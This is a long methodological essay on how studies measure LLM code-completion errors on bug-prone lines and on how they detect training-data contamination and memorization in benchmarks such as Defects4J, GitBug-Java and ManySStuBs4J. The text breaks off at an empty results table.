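Some of the linked reports aren't about bugs. Herzig, Just and Zeller (*It's Not a Bug, It's a Feature*, 2013) spent 725 hours classifying 7,401 resolved reports from five Java projects. Of the reports labeled as bugs, 33.8 percent led to something other than a bug fix, such as a new feor a documentation change. Among the bug-labeled reports that could be matched to a code change, the share was 29 percent. Herzig, Just and Zeller suspect that users label anything unexpected as a bug, that "bug" is the default label in many trackers, and that developers rarely correct the label afterwards.

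Herzig and colleagues recommend using tests to confirm that a bug is real, as Defects4J does. That removes changes to documentation, but it can let some improvements through. For example, their own rules don't count a request to reword an error message as a bug report, but a test that checks the wording would fail before the change and pass after it. Requiring a test also excludes some real bugs. A bug that appears only occasionally, depending on timing, is hard to capture in a test that gives the same result on every run, and the Defects4J maintainers discard tests that don't.

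Even in a commit that fixes a real bug, most changes may have another purpose. For *A Fine-grained Data Set and Analysis of Tangling in Bug Fixing Commits*, Herbold, Trautsch and colleagues (2020) had four people label every changed line in 3,498 bug-fixing commits from 28 Java projects. Only 17 to 32 percent of the changes helped fix the bug, and most of the others were in tests and documentation. In production code, the part that users run, the share was 66 to 87 percent. The ranges are wide partly because the labelers often disagreed. For 14.3 percent of production code lines, no three of the four chose the same label.

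Treating every changed line of production code as a former bug would be wrong for about 13 to 34 percent of those lines. The Defects4J maintainers avoid most of these errors by trimming each patch by hand, and Herbold and colleagues call such data the gold standard. But this work is slow, which is one reason hand-trimmed collections contain only a sample of each project's bugs.

### Fixes that add code

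By keeping only fixes that change existing lines, Guo and colleagues reduced their 697 bugs to 546. The rule mainly removes omissions. In bug 14 from JFreeChart, a method removes a marker from a chart without first checking that the list of markers exists. The fix adds the check:

```
if (markers == null) {
    return false;
}
boolean removed = markers.remove(marker);
```

Only the last line was in the pre-fix version, which crashed when there was no list. Bug 29 from Mockito has the same cause, but there the programmer put the check into an existing line:

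```
description.appendText(wanted.toString());                            (bug)
description.appendText(wanted == null ? "null" : wanted.toString());  (fix)
```

In both the Mockito bug and the JFreeChart bug, the programmer had forgotten that an object might be missing. The rule keeps the first and drops the second because their fixes were typed differently.

Omissions are common. According to *Dissection of a Bug Dataset*, 118 of the first 395 patches, or 30 percent, only add lines. The most common pattern, found in 169 patches, adds or removes a conditional block, such as the check in the JFreeChart example. A model that habitually left out such checks could do well on the remaining 546 tasks.

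The researchers can't have applied the rule as strictly as it sounds. Only 107 of those 395 patches consist entirely of changed lines. If all 395 bugs are among the 697, a strict rule would leave at most those 107 plus the 302 other bugs, or 409 in total. The researchers kept 546, so they must have included many fixes that change one line and also add or delete others.

The exact share of single-line patches is also far below the study's figure of 76.76 percent. In *Towards an automated approach for bug fix pattern detection*, Madeiral, Durieux and colleagues (2018) compared hand-made labels for the 395 patches with the output of a program that recognises types of fix. The labels and the output agreed on 96 single-line patches, or 24 percent of the 395.

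Guo and colleagues cite the original description of Defects4J for their figure of 76.76 percent, but that description covered 357 bugs, and no whole number out of 357 gives that percentage. The figure does match 535 out of 697, so they probably counted their own set and used a looser definition of "single-line".

### Why the rate doesn't apply to ordinary code

The average model in the completion study wrote a buggy line in 27 percent of the tasks. That is not even a rough estimate of the rate in everyday use, because every task involved a line that a person had already got wrong.

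Suppose a program has 100,000 lines, of which 1,000 are tricky. A programmer gets 20 percent of the tricky lines wrong, but only one in 10,000 of the others. That makes about 200 mistakes on tricky lines and 10 elsewhere, an error rate of 0.21 percent. A colleague with the same skill then rewrites just those 210 lines without seeing the earlier attempt. The colleague gets 20 percent of the 200 tricky lines wrong and almost certainly none of the other ten, which is 40 mistakes in 210 lines, or 19 percent. The colleague therefore seems to make mistakes 90 times as often as the first programmer did on the whole program.

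The same selection rules out comparing models with the people who wrote the code. Those people got every bug-prone line in this set wrong, so any model that gets a few right will beat them.

Real bugs of this kind are rare. *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?* (2019) counted simple one-statement bugs in the histories of Java projects and estimated one for every 1,600 lines in a smaller set of projects and one for every 2,500 in a larger set. These figures leave out bugs that nobody has found. If *w* is the share of bug-prone lines, *b* a model's error rate on them and *e* its error rate on all other lines, the overall rate is

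*w* × *b* + (1 − *w*) × *e*

With one bug-prone line in 2,000 and *b* at 27 percent, the bug-prone lines contribute 0.0135 percentage points. The rest depends on *e*:

| Error rate on other lines | Overall error rate |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.11% |
| 1% | 1.01% |
| 5% | 5.01% |

The study doesn't measure *e*, because it scored the normal lines only by their text. Averaging the two groups wouldn't give a realistic rate either, because half of the test lines are bug-prone. Equal groups are common in this field. *Exploring the Naturalness of Buggy Code with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2018), for example, used 10,902 buggy and 10,902 non-buggy lines. Comparing equal groups can help show whether two kinds of line differ, but not how often mistakes occur in real code.

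### Are bug-prone lines harder to complete?

Guo and colleagues conclude that bug-prone code is much harder for models to complete than normal code. GPT-4, their main example, matched the correct text exactly on 12.27 percent of the bug-prone lines and 29.85 percent of the normal ones. However, the bug-prone score counts a match with the historical bug as a failure, which can't happen on a normal line because it has only one reference text.

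Counting matches with either version changes the result. In this table, a near match is any completion that the study put in one of its "close" categories.

| Model | Bug-prone: exact, fix only | Bug-prone: exact, either version | Normal: exact | Bug-prone: exact or near, either version | Normal: exact or near |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 27.7% | 55.5% | 33.5% | 66.1% | 68.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 22.9% | 39.6% | 45.4% | 74.0% | 72.0% |
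| GPT-4 | 12.3% | 23.1% | 29.9% | 60.1% | 61.0% |
| CodeLlama-13B | 10.4% | 18.1% | 26.0% | 51.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma-7B | 6.2% | 9.5% | 18.5% | 44.3% | 55.9% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 5.7% | 10.6% | 15.6% | 38.5% | 48.0% |
| CodeGen-350M | 5.5% | 10.3% | 16.7% | 49.8% | 51.3% |

The fix-only column measures how often a model writes exactly what the maintainers accepted. The "exact or near" columns measure how often it comes close to something a programmer wrote at that point, whether correct or buggy. GPT-4 did almost equally well on both kinds of line in the "exact or near" columns, at 60.1 and 61.0 percent, but on bug-prone lines its answer was often nearer to the bug than to the fix. Gemma reached 44.3 percent on bug-prone lines and 55.9 percent on normal ones, so the bug-prone lines were also harder for it to predict.

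Counting only the fix makes bug-prone lines look harder, since a completion can miss the fix by matching the bug, while counting both versions gives a model two chances to come close and so makes the lines look easier. This second effect is probably small where the bug and the fix are nearly the same, as with `p1` and `p2`.

GPT-4o's exact matches don't follow the pattern of the other models. It reproduced one of the two historical versions on 55.5 percent of the bug-prone lines but matched only 33.5 percent of the normal lines. Most of the normal lines presumably come from the same files, so the two rates should have been about equal if GPT-4o had memorized those files. One possible explanation is that the bug-prone lines appear more often in its training data than the code around them, because researchers have copied the Defects4J bugs and fixes into many papers and datasets. GPT-4o's unusual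 output in this study could also explain the difference.

### What the matching leaves out

The researchers matched the lines by type of statement but not by length, and the paper doesn't report the lengths. Length has a large effect on exact matches. If a model has a 90 percent chance of getting each token right, it will complete a line of six tokens correctly 53 percent of the time and a line of twelve tokens 28 percent of the time. A difference in length could therefore produce a gap like GPT-4's even if the tokens were equally hard to predict.

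Fixes may well be longer than ordinary lines of the same type, because they often add a condition for a case that nobody had thought of. Bug 34 from Mockito is an example:

```
if (m instanceof CapturesArguments) {                                   (bug)
if (m instanceof CapturesArguments && i.getArguments().length > k) {    (fix)
```

The fix adds a check that a list of arguments is long enough. The statement-type rule would allow the fixed line to be compared with any `if` line, even one as simple as the buggy version. A model would then have to predict an unusual correction in one task and an ordinary first draft in the other.

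Older research suggests that bug-prone lines are less predictable. *On the "Naturalness" of Buggy Code* (2015) applied statistical language models to about 8,300 bug-fixing commits from ten Java projects. It measured entropy, which is higher when a model assigns the text a lower probability. Code with bugs tended to have higher entropy than other code, and its entropy tended to fall after the fix.

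The higher entropy fits the results for Gemma, CodeLlama and StarCoder2, which came close to a historical version less often on bug-prone lines. The other four models show little difference. Since entropy falls after a fix, we would expect models to produce the fix more often than the bug. Across the seven models, exact matches are slightly more often to the fix, but near matches are more often to the bug. The language models of 2015 were much simpler, and the newer ones may have been trained on both versions, so we can't tell from the older result which version should be more predictable to the newer models.

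### How much could be chance

With only 546 bugs, some differences between the results could be luck. For a share *p* of *n* independent tasks, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √( *p* (1 − *p*) / *n* )

GPT-4 matched the fix in 67 of 546 tasks (12.3 percent, ± 2.8 percentage points). The gap between this result and its result on normal lines is 17.6 points (± 4.7), which is far too large to be chance, although it may have causes other than past bugs. For exact and near matches with either version, the gap is 0.9 points (± 5.8), which is compatible with no difference. Gemma's gap by the same measure is 11.5 points (± 5.9).

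GPT-4 also exactly matched 67 fixes and 59 bugs. If each of these 126 matches were equally likely to be a fix or a bug, a split at least this uneven would occur about 53 percent of the time, so these numbers provide no evidence that GPT-4 is more likely to reproduce the fix than the bug.

The formula assumes that one task tells us nothing about the next. But bugs from the same project often involve the same programmers, naming habits and libraries, and a model may know one project much better than another. Statisticians describe this with a correlation *ρ* between tasks from the same project. If each project supplies *m* tasks, the margin of error grows by a factor of

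√( 1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ* )

The 546 bugs average about 34 per project across 16 projects. If we assume a correlation of 0.05 between results on bugs from the same project, the margin of error on GPT-4's 12.3 percent grows by a factor of 1.63, from 2.8 to 4.5 points. The 546 bugs then provide only as much information as about 206 independent ones. The 0.05 is illustrative, since the study reports no results by project.

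The projects contribute unequal numbers of bugs, which makes the problem worse. Of the 395 bugs described in *Dissection of a Bug Dataset*, 133 come from Closure Compiler and 26 from JFreeChart. A model that knows Closure Compiler well does better on a third of that collection. Such familiarity may distort the gaps between bug-prone and normal lines less, because the two lines in most pairs come from the same file, and whatever makes a project easy should help with both.

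Only more bugs, preferably from more projects, can reduce the uncertainty about performance on other bugs. More runs and more models help to measure performance on this set. Guo and colleagues tested seven models and ran each task five times, but the 2,730 answers from each model still concern the same 546 bugs.

### A fairer sample

A better study could start from a project's complete history instead of a list of convenient bugs. A good basis would be the corpus that Herbold and colleagues built, which covers 2,328 bugs, includes the complete development history of 23 Java projects, and has a label for each changed line in the fixes. The completion study compares text and never runs the code, so it doesn't need a triggering test for every bug. Dropping that requirement would bring back bugs that are hard to reproduce. Researchers could also read a random sample of other commits to look for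 fixes that aren't in any bug report. At each step, they could record how many bugs they exclude and why.

They could include omissions by cutting the file at the first point where the two versions differ. In the JFreeChart example, the buggy version continues with `boolean removed = markers.remove(marker);` and the fixed version with `if (markers == null) {`. That gives two lines to compare, just as a changed line does.

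Researchers could compare bug fixes with lines that programmers changed for other reasons, such as refactoring. These lines also have an old and a new version, so a model's output can be checked against both versions in either group. If models write the old version equally often in both groups, they probably tend to write older code in general, not buggy code in particular. The researchers would have to match the groups by line length and exclude simple renamings, because the code above the line would show the old name.

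To estimate an everyday error rate, researchers would also need a random sample of all lines in the same projects. They would have to run tests or read the code to check whether each completion works. They could then combine the results for bug-prone and other lines, weighting each kind by how common it is.

Finally, taking fewer bugs from each of many projects would help. With 546 bugs spread over 100 projects and the same assumed correlation of 0.05, the margin of error would grow by 11 percent instead of 63. A practical way to calculate this margin is to draw many random sets of whole projects from the sample, with repeats allowed within a set, and measure how much the result varies between sets.

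## Telling whether a model has seen the bugs and fixes

A better sample of bugs helps less if the model was trained on them. Most companies don't publish their training data, so researchers usually have to look for indirect signs of contamination. They have tried several methods on Defects4J, and the results conflict.

### How bugs and fixes get into training data

The most obvious source is the project itself. Model developers who download JFreeChart's current files for training get the corrected line with `p2`, and those who also collect older versions get the buggy line with `p1`. Other projects may have copied the file before or after the fix.

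The bug collections are public too. The reversed patches in the Defects4J repository show both the faulty and the corrected code, with the correction marked for deletion and the bug for insertion.

A filter that looks for a bug collection's original address will miss copies in other repositories. In *LessLeak-Bench*, Zhou, Weyssow and colleagues (2025) found a complete copy of QuixBugs, a set of 40 short programs with one faulty line each, in the training data of StarCoder, an open model from 2023. They attribute StarCoder's overlap with SWE-bench to discussions from GitHub's issue tracker, which are also in the training data.

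De Koning, Asgari and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Metamorphic Testing Approach to Diagnosing Memorization in LLM-Based Program Repair* that bug fixes and tests also appear in blog posts and academic papers. Guo and colleagues, for example, discuss the `iterator2` line in their paper. Contest programs spread because people post their solutions. Of the 20 repositories that overlapped most with the test collections Zhou and colleagues studied, eight named the practice site LeetCode in their titles. AtCoder solutions, the source of ConDefects, could spread in the same way.

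Contamination can also happen after the main training. Developers often refine a model on exercises written by a stronger model, and those exercises may reproduce a known bug or fix. A model built on StarCoder also starts with whatever StarCoder has learned.

### Searching the training data

If the training data is public, researchers can search it. Ramos and colleagues searched The Stack, the code collection from which StarCoder's training data comes, for the projects behind several bug collections. They found 80 percent of the Defects4J projects in each of the three versions they checked. That probably means four out of five projects. The Defects4J release they used has six, but according to De Koning and colleagues, the data from Ramos and colleagues covers only five of them.

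Zhou and colleagues searched StarCoder's training data for the individual bugs instead and found only two of 483 samples from Defects4J. The two kinds of count also differ for other collections:

| Collection | Projects found in The Stack 1.0 | Samples found in StarCoder's training data |
|---|---|---|
| Defects4J | 80.0% | 2 of 483 (0.4%) |
| GitBug-Java | 61.1% | 0 of 199 |
| BugsInPy (Python) | 94.1% | 55 of 501 (11.0%) |
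| ConDefects (Python programs) | Not checked | 8 of about 2,860 (0.3%) |
| QuixBugs | Not checked | 40 of 40 (100%) |

*GitBug-Java* (Silva, Saavedra and Monperrus, 2024) shows one reason for the difference. It collects 199 bugs that programmers fixed between January and October 2023. The code in StarCoder's training data dates from 2022 at the latest, so it can't include those fixes, even though most of the projects were already in The Stack. It could still include the faulty code, some of which had probably been in the projects for years.

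For Defects4J, whose fixes are much older, the likely reason is the matching rule. Zhou and colleagues broke each text into pairs of neighbouring tokens and compared the sets of pairs with the Jaccard similarity:

*J*(*A*, *B*) = (pairs in both texts) / (pairs in either text)

Human reviewers checked only matches with a similarity of at least 0.7. Suppose a sample is a single function with 150 different pairs, and the training data contains the whole file it came from, with 1,500 pairs. The training data includes the full function, but the similarity is 150/1,500, or 0.1, so the search misses it. The Defects4J samples probably were single functions, since there are only 483 of them, far fewer than the 835 bugs in version 2.0. The QuixBugs programs are complete short files, so the rule works well for them.

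The human reviewers accepted only 1,950 of the about 6,700 pairs that the software proposed as duplicates. We can therefore trust the two Defects4J matches, but the true number may be much higher. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that their software may have missed some duplicates. Their conclusion that contamination is "minimal" for most collections is safer for collections of whole files than for collections of functions cut out of long files.

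Finding a text in the training data doesn't show that the model remembers it or benefits from it. Zhou and colleagues looked for a benefit on APPS, a large set of programming problems. Given one attempt per problem, the 7-billion-parameter version of StarCoder solved 4.4 percent of the problems in its training data and 0.9 percent of the others. The first rate is 4.9 times the second, but it comes from a small group. The published percentages only fit 45 contaminated problems, of which the model solved six within three attempts, or 90, of which it solved twelve. Problems that many people have posted online may also be easier than the rest, which would explain some of the gap.

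When a model's training data is secret, the best substitute for searching it is to search the largest public collection of code. If a bug and its fix appear there, the model has likely seen them, because most companies probably train on the same public code. Finding no match is only weak evidence that the model hasn't seen them, since its developer may have used much more code than the collection contains.

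### Measuring how familiar the code is

Researchers who can't see the training data can test how well a model predicts a text. They don't let it write freely. They give it the real text up to each point and record the probability it assigns to the real next token. The negative log-likelihood, or NLL, averages these probabilities on a logarithmic scale:

NLL = −(1/*n*) × [ log P(*t*₁) + log P(*t*₂ | *t*₁) + … + log P(*t*ₙ | *t*₁, …, *t*ₙ₋₁) ]

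A model that gave every token in a text a probability of 100 percent would have a negative log-likelihood (NLL) of 0. With natural logarithms, an NLL of 0.15 means a typical probability of about 86 percent per token, and an NLL of 0.85 means about 43 percent. At those rates, the model's chance of reproducing a twelve-token line exactly is about 17 percent in the first case and 0.004 percent in the second.

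Ramos and colleagues combined this with 5-gram accuracy. They chose evenly spaced points in each file, gave the model the text before each point, and checked whether its next five tokens matched the real ones exactly. For comparison, they took 250 Java files from projects created in 2024, after filtering out projects that shared code with older ones. The table gives some of their results, with the number of parameters in billions (B):

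| Model | NLL: Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code | 5-gram accuracy: Defects4J | GitBug-Java | New Java code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen 6B | 0.15 | 0.58 | 0.85 | 82% | 55% | 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 64% | 53% | 50% |
| CodeLlama 7B | 0.44 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 64% | 58% | 53% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 0.58 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 51% | 47% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.68 | 0.79 | 1.08 | 44% | 38% | 38% |
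| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.53 | 0.67 | 1.03 | 51% | 45% | 41% |

Models from different families divide text into tokens differently, so only the numbers within a row are comparable.

The evidence is strongest for CodeGen. Given the first part of a function from bug 39 in Commons Lang, it wrote the next twelve lines of the fixed version word for word, including the comments. There are many ways to phrase a comment, so an exact match is hard to explain unless the model had memorized the code.

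For Llama 3.1, the size of the gap depends on the measure. The 70B model's NLL is about twice as high on new Java code as on Defects4J, whereas CodeGen's is almost six times as high. Llama's 5-gram accuracy differs by only 10 percentage points, compared with 34 for CodeGen. Ramos and colleagues therefore describe the signs of memorization in Llama as limited. But the absolute difference in NLL is 0.50, not far below CodeGen's 0.70. Llama's typical probability per token rises substantially, from 36 percent on new code to 59 percent on Defects4J.

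Exposure is only one possible cause of that increase. The projects in Defects4J are well-established libraries with consistent naming and many comments, and new projects may be harder to predict. GitBug-Java is probably a better comparison because it also draws on established projects, and the 70B model's gap shrinks to 0.14 when measured against it. However, 29 of GitBug-Java's 199 bugs come from Jsoup, which is also in recent releases of Defects4J, and models may have been trained on GitBug-Java's other projects too, so this comparison could understate how much a model has memorized.

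Both measures also improve as models get better at predicting code in general. In a statistical analysis across their models and collections, Ramos and colleagues found that each additional trillion tokens of training was associated with an NLL about 0.014 lower and a 5-gram accuracy 0.6 percentage points higher. A low NLL is therefore weak evidence that a model has seen the code, unless it is compared with the NLL on code the model hasn't seen.

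The 5-gram measure can count equivalent code as a mismatch because of formatting. In one test, Llama 3.1 70B put a line break after an opening bracket where the original had none, so the five tokens didn't match even though the code was equivalent. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model hasn't memorized a file.

Zhou and colleagues tested whether familiarity can identify individual texts from the training data. They took 1,300 samples, half of which they had confirmed in StarCoder's training data, and ranked them by perplexity, another form of the same measure:

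perplexity = *e*^NLL

Low perplexity was not a reliable sign of exposure in this test. Only 40 to 50 percent of the samples with the lowest perplexity came from the training data, no better than a random choice. The test was difficult, though, because the half of the samples from outside the training data were texts that the search software had flagged as similar to it and the reviewers had then judged different. Many of them would probably have low perplexity too. The samples also mixed programming languages and tasks, some of which are more predictable than others. Perplexity may work better for comparing large groups of similar files, which is how Ramos and colleagues used it.

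Even then, it can't show which version of a file the model has seen. Ramos and colleagues measured only the fixed files, and a fixed file usually differs from the buggy one in a few lines. If a model gives `p1` a probability of 90 percent in the JFreeChart line and `p2` 10 percent, switching from one version to the other changes that token's contribution by about 2.2. In a file of 5,000 tokens, that changes the average by 0.0004, far too little to notice beside the differences in the table. As Ramos and colleagues note, a model trained on only the buggy files would also score well on the fixed ones.

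### Changing the code and testing again

Changing the surrounding code may confuse a model that repairs a bug from memory, or reveal that it is doing so. One way to test this is to change what the code is supposed to do, so that the original fix is no longer right. Suppose JFreeChart's method received three paths and had to compare the first with the third. A model that still replaced the second `p1` with `p2` would probably be remembering the real fix.

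After large changes to the buggy code in Defects4J, GPT-3.5 and CodeLlama 7B still produced the original fix for about 82 and 88 percent of the bugs, respectively. This is stronger evidence that they had seen the fixes than an ordinary exact match, because a model that worked from the new code should have reached a different answer. The strength of the evidence depends on how thoroughly the changes ruled out the old fix. If the fix is a common one, such as a check for a missing object, a model might also produce it without having seen the bug.

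De Koning and colleagues instead changed how the code looked while keeping its behaviour the same. They used nine kinds of rewriting, which included:

- giving functions, parameters and variables new names with a similar meaning
- replacing a `for` loop with a `while` loop
- swapping the two sides of a comparison, so that `a > b` becomes `b < a`
- turning an `else if` into an `if` nested inside the `else`

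A programmer who understood the bug could fix it in either the original or the rewritten code. De Koning and colleagues gave seven models the buggy function, its documentation, a failing test and the error message, ten times with the original code and ten times with the rewritten code. An answer counted as a success if at least one of its patches passed all the tests. The results below cover only the bugs that a model fixed at least once in the original code.

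| Model | Bugs | Success on the original | Success on the rewritten code | Drop in percentage points | Drop relative to the original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 409 | 77.3% | 72.4% | 4.9 | 6% |
| GPT-4o | 349 | 65.9% | 61.9% | 4.0 | 6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 279 | 57.2% | 51.4% | 5.8 | 10% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 201 | 44.4% | 36.1% | 8.3 | 19% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 179 | 35.1% | 19.1% | 16.0 | 46% |
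| Mistral 7B | 110 | 25.6% | 18.7% | 6.9 | 27% |
| StarCoder2 7B | 36 | 13.9% | 6.1% | 7.8 | 56% |

The paper gives the drops as 4.1 to 15.98 percent, but these are percentage points, and the lower figure should be 4.01 according to the detailed results. In relative terms, Llama lost almost half of its successes and StarCoder2 lost more than half.

Part of each drop comes from the way the bugs were selected. If a model has a probability *p* of fixing a bug in one attempt, its average success rate on the bugs that it fixes at least once in ten attempts is

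*p* / ( 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁰ )

For *p* = 6 percent, this is 13 percent, because it leaves out the bugs that the model, by chance, never fixed. If the researchers reran the same prompts on the remaining bugs, the average would fall to 6 percent. StarCoder2's results, 13.9 and 6.1 percent, are almost the same, so they provide hardly any evidence that rewriting the code made a difference.

This effect can't exceed ten percentage points, so it doesn't account for all of Llama's drop. It should also be small for bugs that a model fixes most of the time, which make up a large part of the results for Claude and GPT-4o. The researchers could have removed it by using one set of runs to select the bugs and another to measure the success rate on the original code.

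The drops could have causes other than memory. A nested `if` is slightly harder to follow than an `else if`, and programmers write it less often, so a model may have more trouble with it even in code it has never seen. De Koning and colleagues looked for a link with memory by comparing the drops with NLL, which they could calculate for the four open models. The drops were largest for the most familiar fifth of the bugs. Within the more familiar half, the correlations between familiarity and the size of the drop were 0.17 for Llama, 0.22 for Mistral, 0.30 for Gemma and 0.40 for StarCoder2, though the StarCoder2 correlation was not statistically significant.

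These correlations are weak to moderate, although the paper's summary calls the link strong. For three of the models, the drops grew again for the least familiar bugs, where memory is an unlikely cause. A model may also start with a higher success rate on familiar code, which leaves more room for a drop.

### Whether GitBug-Java is new to these models

De Koning and colleagues also used GitBug-Java, whose bugs they say postdate the models' training cutoffs. After the rewriting, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate on these bugs rose by 0.3 percentage points and GPT-4o's by 1.8, while GPT-4o-mini's fell by 8.7. None of these changes was statistically significant. At first sight, these results seem consistent with memory having caused the drops on Defects4J.

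The dates don't support that description. When Silva and colleagues wrote their paper in 2023, they could say that the bugs were newer than the training data of all notable models. But De Koning and colleagues themselves give cutoffs of October 2023 for GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini and about November 2023 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The fixes date from January to October 2023, so all three models could have seen nearly all of them. The four open models have no results on GitBug-Java in De Koning and colleagues' main comparison. Ramos and colleagues list 2024 cutoffs for three of them, Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and StarCoder2, but give none for Mistral. We therefore can't assume that GitBug-Java is new to any of the seven models.

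The comparison may still reflect how often a text appears in training. People have been copying and discussing the Defects4J bugs for many years, whereas a fix from the summer of 2023 had only a few months to spread before these cutoffs. A model may not memorize a fix that appears only once or twice in its training data.

The samples are also small. Claude could fix 37 of the GitBug-Java bugs, GPT-4o 17 and GPT-4o-mini 15, so a few bugs can change such an average a lot. Individual results did change substantially, with GPT-4o's success rate on one bug falling from 90 to 50 percent. More than half of the GitBug-Java bugs come from two projects, Jsoup and a vehicle-tracking program called Traccar, so the results may not apply to other recent Java code.

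### A test in which Defects4J looks less memorized

Djiré, Barr and colleagues (2026), in *Learned or Memorized?*, reached almost the opposite conclusion about Defects4J. They tested eight open code models, including versions of StarCoder, CodeLlama and Qwen-Coder, on 19 collections of tasks. For program repair, they replaced variable names with random ones, a few at first and then more, up to a maximum of five steps. At each step they asked the model for several answers and averaged the scores. If *m*ₖ is the average score at step *k*, the sensitivity is the largest drop from one step to the next:

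sensitivity = max over *k* of ( *m*ₖ − *m*ₖ₊₁ )

Suppose a model scores 0.80, 0.78, 0.76, 0.36, 0.35 and 0.34 as the names change. Its sensitivity is 0.40, the size of the sudden drop from 0.76 to 0.36. A model that declines steadily from 0.80 to 0.30 in steps of 0.10 has a sensitivity of only 0.10, although it ends with a lower score. The idea is that a model relying on memory gets worse abruptly when the text no longer matches, while one relying on understanding gets worse gradually.

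The sensitivity was between 0.2 and 0.4 on Defects4J, and between 0.5 and 0.8 on the other two repair collections, QuixBugs and ConDefects. For most models it was highest on ConDefects, where the median was about 0.7. Djiré and colleagues conclude that the models may have learned general lessons from code like that in Defects4J and that concerns about contamination may be exaggerated.

They also offer another explanation, which would reverse that conclusion. A model that has seen many slightly different copies of a text may learn to recognise it despite small changes, and would then pass the renaming test because it remembered the code so well. The Defects4J projects are the kind of code that people copy and modify. Low sensitivity can therefore come from understanding or from very strong memory. Djiré and colleagues accept that high sensitivity can also mean two things, either that a model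 has memorized a task or that it knows too little to cope with the change. If the cause is memorization, the memory is weaker than in a model that passes the test by remembering the code.

The results for the other two collections, QuixBugs and ConDefects, show how serious this problem is. All of QuixBugs was in the training data of the original StarCoder, but Zhou and colleagues found only 0.3 percent of the ConDefects programs there. The models in the renaming test are mostly newer and may have been trained on more of ConDefects, but nothing suggests that they were trained on it more often than on QuixBugs. If the test measured exposure, QuixBugs should have had clearly higher sensitivity than ConDefects, but sensitivity was high for both.

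Wu and colleagues accepted only pairs with a single faulty statement into ConDefects, and each program is complete in one file. This doesn't match how Djiré and colleagues explain the collection's high score, which they attribute to bugs that span several functions or require understanding a whole module.

The type of code may be a better explanation. A short contest program consists largely of variables, as in this line from the invented example:

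```
best = max(best, abs(a[i + 1] - a[i]))
```

Replacing `best`, `a` and `i` with random names leaves only `max` and `abs` to suggest what the line does. In the JFreeChart line, renaming would leave `getPathIterator` unchanged, along with the names of the classes and other methods in the file. Replacing the same number of names therefore removes much more information from a contest program than from a Java library.

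The scoring may add to the difference because it uses the edit distance between the model's answer and a reference solution. If a model correctly repairs the renamed program and keeps the random names, its answer will differ from the reference unless the software changes the names back. In a short program full of variables, that would lower the score considerably. Also, a model that does badly on the original code can't lose many points. Defects4J bugs are harder to repair than the short QuixBugs programs, which could keep their sensitivity low for reasons unrelated to memory.

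### Why the methods disagree

The two rewriting studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. De Koning and colleagues found that new names alone rarely reduced the success rate, except for Gemma. For Claude and GPT-4o, the clearest drops came from nesting the `if` statements, sometimes combined with new names. Djiré and colleagues changed only the names. We would roughly expect both studies to show low sensitivity to renaming on Defects4J.

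De Koning and colleagues compared original and rewritten versions of the same bugs, which keeps their difficulty constant. Djiré and colleagues compared Defects4J with collections of much shorter programs, so differences in length, language and naming can look like differences in memorization. The second study's results are therefore more useful for comparing models on one collection than for comparing collections.

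The search that found 80 percent counted projects, while the one that found 0.4 percent looked for close copies of individual samples, so both figures can be correct. Neither is an estimate of how many Defects4J fixes a model has memorized.

Most models have very likely seen code from Defects4J, and there is good evidence that CodeGen has memorized some of it. The drop of four or five percentage points for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o is compatible with some help from memory, but it doesn't measure how much. A model could remember a fix well enough to reproduce it in rewritten code, and then its score wouldn't fall at all. A model's score minus the drop is therefore not a reliable measure of its real ability.

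Measures of memorization can give conflicting results even in controlled experiments, where researchers know how often a model has seen each text. A better approach is to compare two models that differ in what they have seen. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) compares two stages of Olmo 3, an open model with 32 billion parameters. Only the later stage had seen the target code in training. Both received the opening lines of Python functions and wrote the rest. The later stage reproduced the logic of the target code even where it wrote different text, which negative log-likelihood and 5-gram accuracy aren't designed to detect.

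The later stage had also received more training overall, so some of its advantage may come from greater skill. For a cleaner test on Defects4J, researchers would have to train two models on the same data and add the bugs and fixes for only one. To find out whether the bugs or the fixes have more influence, they would also need models that had seen only one or the other.

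## Whether a model repeats the version it has seen

Researchers can sort bugs by which version is in an existing model's training data, which avoids the expense of training separate models on bugs and on fixes. In *Model See, Model Do*, Al-Kaswan, Spiess and colleagues did this with 16,899 bug-fix pairs, following up an earlier finding that Codex wrote the historical bug about twice as often as the fix. Both studies took their bugs from ManySStuBs4J, where the bugs are much simpler than most of those in Defects4J.

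### Simple bugs, collected without tests

Karampatsis and Sutton built ManySStuBs4J, described in *How Often Do Single-Statement Bugs Occur?*, to collect mistakes that are hard to spot but easy to correct. ("SStuB" is short for "simple stupid bug".) They searched the histories of 1,000 popular Java projects for commits whose messages contain a word such as "fix", "bug" or "issue", and kept changes to single statements. After removing renamings, they compared each change with 16 patterns, such as a wrong variable, a wrong number or a missing condition. They found 63,923 matches, counting some bugs under more than one pattern. The `p1` mistake in JFreeChart would fit the pattern for calling a method on the wrong object.

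The collection doesn't require a test that triggers the bug, so it can include bugs that no test ever caught, but some of the changes may not correct a bug at all. Karampatsis and Sutton checked 100 commits and found that the keywords had correctly identified 94 of them as bug fixes. If a programmer raised a time limit from 10 to 20 seconds in a commit that mentions an "issue", the collection could list 10 as the bug, and a model would have no way to predict that the limit was later changed to 20.

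### Codex and the historical bugs

In *Large Language Models and Simple, Stupid Bugs*, Jesse, Ahmed and colleagues (2023) removed pairs of buggy and fixed code whose commits made other changes, so that the code above the bug would be the same in both versions. This left 34,595 pairs, or 16,899 after removing duplicates.

They cut each file just before the faulty code, even if that was mid-line. In one task, the code stops after `if (`. The buggy version continues with `paintBorder.top >= 1` and the fixed version with `paintBorder.top > 1`. Each model received as much of the preceding code as it could take and wrote one completion of 64 tokens. The completion counted as a bug or a fix if it contained the complete text of either, ignoring spaces.

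| Model | Wrote the bug | Wrote the fix | Neither | Bugs per fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
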